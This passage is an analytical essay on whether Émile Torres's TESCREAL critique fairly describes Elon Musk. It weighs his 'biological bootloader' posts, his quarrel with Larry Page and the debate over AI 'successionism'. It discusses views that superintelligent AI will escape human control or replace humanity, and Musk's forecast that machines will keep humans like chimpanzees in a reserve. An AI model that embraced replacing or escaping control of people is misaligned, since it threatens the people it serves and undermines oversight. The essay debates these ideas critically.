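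This shared premise makes sense of what Musk did. Someone who thinks that AGI will soon decide humanity's fate has a reason to want everyone to slow down and, if they won't, to want to get there first. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, likewise argues that fear of an apocalypse drives the whole group to develop AGI before anyone else does, despite temporary calls to stop.

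The label "TESCREAList" fits both signing a call for an AI pause and starting an AI laboratory, so neither act is evidence for it. If Musk had refused to sign, Torres could have classed him with Andreessen, and if he had signed and then stayed out of AI, Torres could have classed him as a moderate or a doomer.

The label still excludes people, including Torres, who oppose AGI because they don't want a posthuman future at all. It includes Yudkowsky, even though he would halt AI research indefinitely, because he hopes that humanity will reach the stars one day. Torres and Yudkowsky differ in what they ultimately want, which we learn mainly from what they say. Musk's statements about Mars and consciousness group him with Yudkowsky, and his conduct in AI adds very little evidence.

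Competition is also a plausible motive for both acts. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have given a new company time to catch up. Critics had made similar accusations years earlier. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses their claims that Musk talks about AI risk to win a technical race or increase sales, and responds that he gave $10 million for AI safety two years before the first of those claims. The gift is good evidence that his concern came before any commercial advantage he got from expressing it, but it can't show why he acted as he did in 2023, when he had a company to build.

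Musk's stated reasons for co-founding OpenAI point to another motive. *ASI as the New God* (2024) reports that he claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company began as a nonprofit meant to counter the danger of a monopoly over AGI, then abandoned that mission. Someone can fear one company controlling a powerful technology without having any view about the far future. Torres accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google and insists only that it is "part of the picture". They don't say how large a part it is for those companies or for Musk.

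### Replies to the acronym

Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman, and Torres writes as though accepting one of the seven ideas meant accepting the rest. The objection is right, but it defends Musk less well than the people Brennan has in mind, because Musk has publicly endorsed longtermism and runs a company with transhumanist aims. Even so, Torres can't infer from those two ideas that Musk accepts the other five.

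Brennan also doubts that the beliefs are as dangerous as Torres says. Moral philosophers discuss repugnant thought experiments all the time, and Torres had found little evidence that effective altruists or longtermists act on theirs. People in these movements speak of "getting off the crazy train" when they refuse to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan adds that the disagreement over AI is mostly about facts, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Musk's fear of AI likewise requires no theory about future people.

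Brennan goes too far in attributing to Torres "a complete rejection of technological progress". Brennan relies largely on a passage in which Torres called for slowing or completely halting innovation. But in the October 2023 interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told the writer R.U. Sirius that editing embryos to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances.

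Eli Sennesh and James Hughes criticized the acronym on 12 June 2023, three days before Torres's Truthdig essay appeared, so they were responding to earlier uses of it. Hughes is a democratic socialist and a longtime transhumanist. They called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. They were still making the case in 2025, when the first question in the notes for Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* was what is wrong with the acronym.

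If the tenets conflict, nobody can consistently endorse all seven, which is a serious problem for the stricter definition. The looser definition avoids this problem because a person can have links to movements that disagree. "Conspiracy theory" seems too strong, since Torres relies on public statements and open affiliations. But Torres has also written of the movement "infiltrating" foreign policy circles and the United Nations, and language like that invites the accusation.

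In the interview with Sirius, Torres agreed that transhumanists vary, but called Hughes's influence minor next to Bostrom's. Torres said the term is meant to capture a techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects" of it. This concedes a good deal, because a label designed to pick out the worst of a movement will misdescribe its milder members, and the dispute is over whether Musk is one of them.

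Torres also said that many people in Silicon Valley hold such views without using the names, and that TESCREALism is what the writer Richard Hanania calls the "tech right". Musk may fit both labels, but the Truthdig essay also names MacAskill as a TESCREAList, and he hardly belongs to the tech right.

Others have objected to the way Torres and Gebru argue. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the framework "highly polemical" and said that it leaves out many strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the omissions. An EA Forum post, *Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, applies Torres and Gebru's historical method to their own ideas, tracing their talk of a secular religion to twentieth-century arguments about Christian ideas of a coming golden age. But neither this ancestry nor transhumanism's roots in eugenics makes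 the ideas false.

Few of these replies have much to do with Musk. Brennan never mentions him, and Sennesh and Hughes object to the acronym. The novelist Charles Stross, by contrast, puts Musk first in a list of billionaires in a December 2023 opinion piece for Scientific American. Stross argues that such men should stop trying to build the futures they read about in their youth. He endorses Gebru and Torres's account and says that TESCREAL gives rich men an appealing excuse for enriching themselves. As evidence, he cites Musk's plans for Mars and the barges on which SpaceX lands its rockets, which Musk named after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels.

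Stross sides with Torres, but parts of his account fit poorly with Torres's. The barges are evidence that Musk loves science fiction, which is the main alternative to longtermism as an explanation of his plans, and Banks's novels describe a socialist utopia. Stross also traces the "C" in the acronym to Russian cosmism, a mystical tradition that goes back to the philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, whereas Torres illustrates it with Goertzel's manifesto.

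Two writers defended the billionaires, though both were answering Stross. In January 2024 James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in "Billionaires Dreaming Of a Sci-Fi Future Is a Good Thing" that the men Stross criticised have done a great deal to advance society. His argument is about whether their sci-fi ambitions do good, and it gives no reason to doubt that Musk has them. The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that Stross had no credible example of a billionaire mistaking a cautionary tale for a plan to follow.

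## 2025 and 2026: the charge that Musk accepts the replacement of humanity by AI

In 2025 Torres began to quote Musk in support of a graver charge, that many people in Silicon Valley expect machines to take over from humans and some are glad about it. Torres had earlier warned that longtermists would neglect living people for the sake of an enormous future population. Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionism" for the view that it would be good for digital beings to replace humanity.

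*The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, which Torres published in Truthdig on 25 April 2025, uses Musk as its first example. Torres quoted a 2024 interview in which Musk said that biological minds would eventually account for less than 1 per cent of intelligence, and that "almost all intelligence will be digital". They also quoted a newer post on X, in which Musk wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system. Torres took the post to mean that humanity's purpose is to give rise to superintelligent AI.

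Musk didn't mention a purpose in either remark. The figure of 1 per cent also doesn't imply that anyone dies. The biological share would be 1 per cent if computers did ninety-nine times as much thinking as all living people together.

To judge these remarks, we need a distinction from Torres's essay between descriptive claims, about what is or will be the case, and normative claims, about what ought to be. Torres thinks nearly everyone in Silicon Valley accepts the descriptive claim that the future will be digital whether we like it or not, and that many also accept the normative claim that we should help bring it about. Torres's examples of people who accept the normative claim include Google co-founder Larry Page, who called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wants us to "embrace and prepare for" succession.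 They also include Yudkowsky, who would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun.

Musk isn't on that list. Torres's quotations show that he predicts a mostly digital future, not that he wants people to disappear from it.

In the 2024 interview, Musk even gave a reason for keeping people. He said that circuit boards do badly outdoors and that biological intelligence could serve as a "backstop" if AI turned out to be brittle. People would have to exist to fill that role, but this is a rather cold reason for keeping them, because it rests on their use as a backup and would no longer apply once the machines proved sturdy enough.

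The bootloader remark was also more than ten years old. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* dates the first version to 3 August 2014, and a post on the blog kottke.org, *Superintelligence*, quotes it: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk added that this was, "unfortunately", increasingly probable. In 2025 he repeated the forecast without "hope" or "unfortunately". He may have changed his mind, or just shortened an old line that his followers knew. Torres didn't mention the earlier version, which would have shown readers that Musk once thought the outcome was bad.

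### What "extinction" means

In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, published in Truthdig on 19 June 2025, Torres explained how someone can warn about human extinction and still be a pro-extinctionist. Torres distinguished "terminal extinction", in which our species disappears for ever, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no successors, such as superintelligent AIs or genetically modified posthumans. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which thinks that creatures like us are bound to destroy the biosphere, wants final extinction. Many TESCREALists, Torres argued, would consider that a tragedy but would be content with terminal extinction once posthumans have arrived. When they say that humanity must not go extinct, they may only mean that we must leave successors.

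Torres also described "extinction neutralism", the attitude of people who don't much care whether humans survive once posthumans are in charge. Torres argued that this amounts to pro-extinctionism in practice, because posthumans would have better uses for the resources that humans consume.

That last step is a prediction about what posthumans would do. If it is right, people who hope to live alongside superintelligent machines are making a terrible mistake, and their plans are dangerous. But it doesn't follow that they want that outcome. By treating the two views as one, Torres blurs the distinction they drew in April between predicting an outcome and wanting it.

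Torres didn't name Musk in the June essay, though they put one of his favourite phrases, "light of consciousness", in quotation marks. Interviewers brought him back into the discussion. After a July conversation in the British magazine Tribune (Torres and Midlane, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, 2025), the journalist Doug Henwood asked Torres about the bootloader post in an interview that Jacobin (2025) published in November. Henwood asked whether Musk meant that superintelligence would leave humans "totally in the dust", and Torres replied, "Yes, exactly," according to the full text on ZNetwork. Torres also said that Musk sees himself as a messiah in cosmic history, and said of the different camps in Silicon Valley that "they're all pro-extinctionist". Torres offered no new statement in which Musk said he wanted humans gone.

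Torres did offer new evidence about population. Someone had tweeted that white people make up about 8 per cent of the world, and Musk had replied with something like "and declining fast". In 2022 Torres had nothing showing that Musk cared which groups were shrinking, and this reply better supports that reading. It doesn't establish Torres's further claim that Musk "basically thinks that white people are superior". It is also hard to reconcile with the charge of pro-extinctionism, since someone who expects and welcomes a world without humans has little reason to worry about birth rates.

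### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk also uses the word "extinctionist". In an interview with Tablet magazine, released on 1 December 2026, he complained about the leader of an extinctionist group who would prefer a planet with no people to one with eight billion. He suggested that people who think this should start with themselves. His complaint doesn't answer Torres's charge, because a pro-extinctionist of the Silicon Valley kind would also object to final extinction.

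His quarrel with Page answers the charge better. He retold it in the same interview, which appears in edited Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month, and they often discussed the future of AI. At his birthday party in Napa Valley, Musk told Page they had to make sure that humans, and not only machine consciousness, still existed in the future. Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk describes this as the last straw. He says he decided to start OpenAI because Google had most of the world's best AI researchers and computing power, and the man in charge didn't seem to care whether humanity survived.

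Musk was objecting to terminal extinction, which Torres thinks TESCREALists are willing to accept. He can't have been objecting to final extinction, because Page's future would have had plenty of minds in it. Torres's April essay presents Musk and Page as advocates of the same vision and omits their falling-out over this part of it. The story comes from Musk and suits him in his dispute with OpenAI, but it matches the tone of his 2014 post, which he wrote before OpenAI existed.

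It is harder to reconcile with what he has built since. In 2025 he told Senator Ted Cruz that there was a 20 per cent chance of killer robots annihilating humanity. "Astronomical Waste" puts safety far ahead of speed, so someone who accepted its argument and believed the 20 per cent figure should build stronger AI only if their involvement improves humanity's odds of survival. Musk more or less says that his does. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of his October 2026 conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he still thinks that the danger is real but that nobody can stop the race alone, and he would rather take part and try to steer it than watch.

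This is a convenient view for the owner of an AI company, and there are reasons to doubt the steering. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz referred to discussions of "safety, or the lack thereof, at xAI". Still, a person can accept some risk of an outcome without hoping for it. Musk's conduct supports a charge of recklessness much better than one of pro-extinctionism.

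### Foreign aid and the Department of Government Efficiency

For about four months in 2025, Musk was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in Donald Trump's administration. DOGE helped to dismantle USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and Musk joked that he and his staff had "spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper". *The Techno-Futuristic Philosophy Behind Elon Musk's Mania* (Purdy, 2025) brought the idea that longtermism explains Musk to readers of The New York Times. This is the feature that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

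Matthew Purdy's argument resembles the one Torres made in Salon in 2022. Purdy suggested that if countless future lives depend on Musk reaching Mars, it would make sense to Musk to cut tens of billions of dollars from programmes for the poor. Two months later the government gave SpaceX $5.9 billion in contracts. Torres did not discuss the cuts in either of the 2025 Truthdig essays or the interview with Henwood.

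Longtermists don't recommend such cuts, and Purdy doesn't cite one who did. A government that cancels malaria programmes doesn't thereby spend anything on preventing extinction, though strong longtermism may imply that a donor's next dollar would do more good against extinction than against malaria. MacAskill objected to dismantling international institutions, and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay inspired effective altruism, said that anyone "altruistic at all" would have given more attention to the effect on hundreds of millions of people.

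Musk gave a different explanation, blaming waste and empathy. He called empathy "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization" and told the podcaster Joe Rogan that it was leading to civilisational suicide, though he added that empathy is good but people need to think it through. Effective altruists would agree that empathy needs thinking through, but they have mostly used that idea to argue for sending more money to poor countries.

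Purdy's best observation is that any threat Musk fights becomes existential by definition. He has spoken in these terms about AI, birth rates and the "woke mind virus", and he told supporters that a Wisconsin court election might affect the destiny of humanity. This habit of mind can justify nearly anything he wants to do, so it does little to explain why he chose to cut aid. It also doesn't have to come from longtermism. The email that urged federal workers to resign was titled "Fork in the Road", as was an earlier one Musk had sent to Twitter's staff. Scientific American's *Why Elon Musk's 'Fork in the Road' Is Really a Dead End* connects the phrase to the technology industry's preoccupation with existential threats, and finds the same all-or-nothing thinking in the cold war.

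Purdy also noted that Musk did not explicitly identify with any movement that others had defined, at least until he joined Trump's. This is a fair reason not to read too much into "a close match for my philosophy", which Musk had written three years earlier.

### "Muskism" and "Muskian futurism"

The most developed rival account is *Muskism: A Guide for the Perplexed*, a 2026 book by the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff. They begin with apartheid South Africa, where they argue Musk's upbringing taught him "fortress futurism". They define this as "the belief that technology can strengthen self-reliance in a hostile world" (quoted in a University of Technology Sydney review, UTS 2026). To this they add video games, science fiction and online trolling. According to the United States Studies Centre's summary, they think the mixture falls short of an ideology but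 represents an important strand of right-wing capitalism.

Slobodian and Tarnoff's account explains several things about Musk that longtermism leaves unclear. They discuss his relationship with the state in a Verfassungsblog interview, *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026). Governments now rely deeply on his companies, and a theory about self-reliance explains that business, because he can sell them the rockets and satellites they need to feel secure. The theory also explains his behaviour online, which nothing in MacAskill's or Bostrom's work would lead anyone to expect. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, Slobodian and Tarnoff write that "trolling is infrastructure", a way for Musk to test whether he can get round the press, elections and other checks on him.

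"Muskism" is less able to explain the evidence that Torres relies on. A fortress-builder might want a colony on Mars, but he has no obvious reason to give $10 million for other people's research on AI safety, or to fall out with a friend over whether machines should inherit the universe. *Elon Musk Represents the Right's New Reactionary Modernism* (2026), a review in Jacobin, criticizes the book for concentrating on ideology and obscuring the economic and political forces that helped Musk rise. That criticism applies more strongly to Torres. Cuenca and Caro come closer to answering it in *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower* (2024), where they argue that Musk's outlook, put into practice, fits his commercial interests.

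The paper *Muskian Futurism* treats Musk as the most popular spokesperson for ideas that already existed, which is close to Torres's remark in April 2025 that Musk inherited his vision of the future. The paper is more useful than Torres or "Muskism" for understanding Musk's admirers, whom it describes as indifferent to his "shameless pursuit of self-interest". Because it focuses less on Musk himself, it offers little evidence about whether he believes what he says.

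### The SpaceX filing and Musk's statements in late 2026

By May 2026 Musk's favourite phrases had become SpaceX's official mission. The company had bought xAI, which had merged with X, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported. In its filing to sell shares to the public, quoted by Fortune (2026), SpaceX gives its mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the true nature of the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". The last part doesn't specify human consciousness, so a future in which only machines leave the solar system would satisfy it.

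In an earlier filing for a million satellites carrying AI data centres, SpaceX described them as a first step towards a "Kardashev Type II civilization", one that uses all the energy of its star. Bostrom's paper likewise begins with starlight going to waste, although the Kardashev scale is decades older. But Jalopnik reported in *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* that the company was more cautious about these plans in its share-offering documents. SpaceX also had a practical reason to talk about the distant future. The combined business lost $4.9 billion in 2025, and Maréchal (2026) argues in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that much of its pitch to investors depended on the imminent arrival of superintelligence. The share sale in June briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

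On 5 October 2026 Musk returned to his old metaphor, posting that propagating "super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) said the post recast his earlier warning. Nine days after the post, Torres (2026) reported in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people had taken Musk to mean that superintelligence should replace our species. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said that Torres had long warned of this.

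This post is the best evidence for Torres's charge. In 2014 Musk hoped that we weren't a bootloader, in 2025 he said that we probably were, and in this post he described how a bootloader could succeed. That is a normative claim, and it doesn't require that humans survive, though it doesn't say that they should die out either. Someone can think it would be a triumph for humanity to send its machines to other stars and still want people to go on living at home.

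In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes the "replacement view" from the "coexistence view", which welcomes posthumans but wants humans to live alongside them. Torres considers coexistence "totally implausible" because humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources. The day before, Torres had posted a new definition of a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts "the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". Musk easily meets this definition, but so would many people who disagree with one another about whether humans should survive.

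By then, Torres's interest in Musk was partly political. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, published on 9 November, Torres (2026) celebrated the results of elections on which Musk had, in Torres's words, wasted half a billion dollars. Torres also announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute".

In the Tablet interview three weeks later, Musk said that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans shouldn't bow out because of it. His preferred future is the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where friendly superintelligent machines help humans flourish. He also liked an idea he had heard at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, of building AI to maximise all humanity's freedom of action, a goal an AI can't pursue without humans. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) adds that he wants people to have more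 children and settle beyond Earth, because civilisation needs a backup.

Musk described the common aim of Tesla, SpaceX and X as enlarging the future "light cone" of consciousness, roughly the part of space and time it can reach. The Chinese reports differ in an important way, as 虎嗅网 has him speaking of human consciousness and 凤凰网 only of consciousness. He again credited the aim to Douglas Adams and the search for the right questions.

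Musk's stated position in December 2026 was the coexistence view, and Torres's objection to it is serious. Musk told Isaacson in October that humans are unlikely to keep control of machines a million times cleverer than they are. He expects such machines to treat us much as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and he wants to make them curious so that they find human civilisation worth preserving. In June 2025, Torres had used humans surviving like gorillas in a zoo as an example of what an extinction neutralist would tolerate. Musk offers the reserve as a reason for hope, but a curious machine might be satisfied with far fewer than eight billion people.
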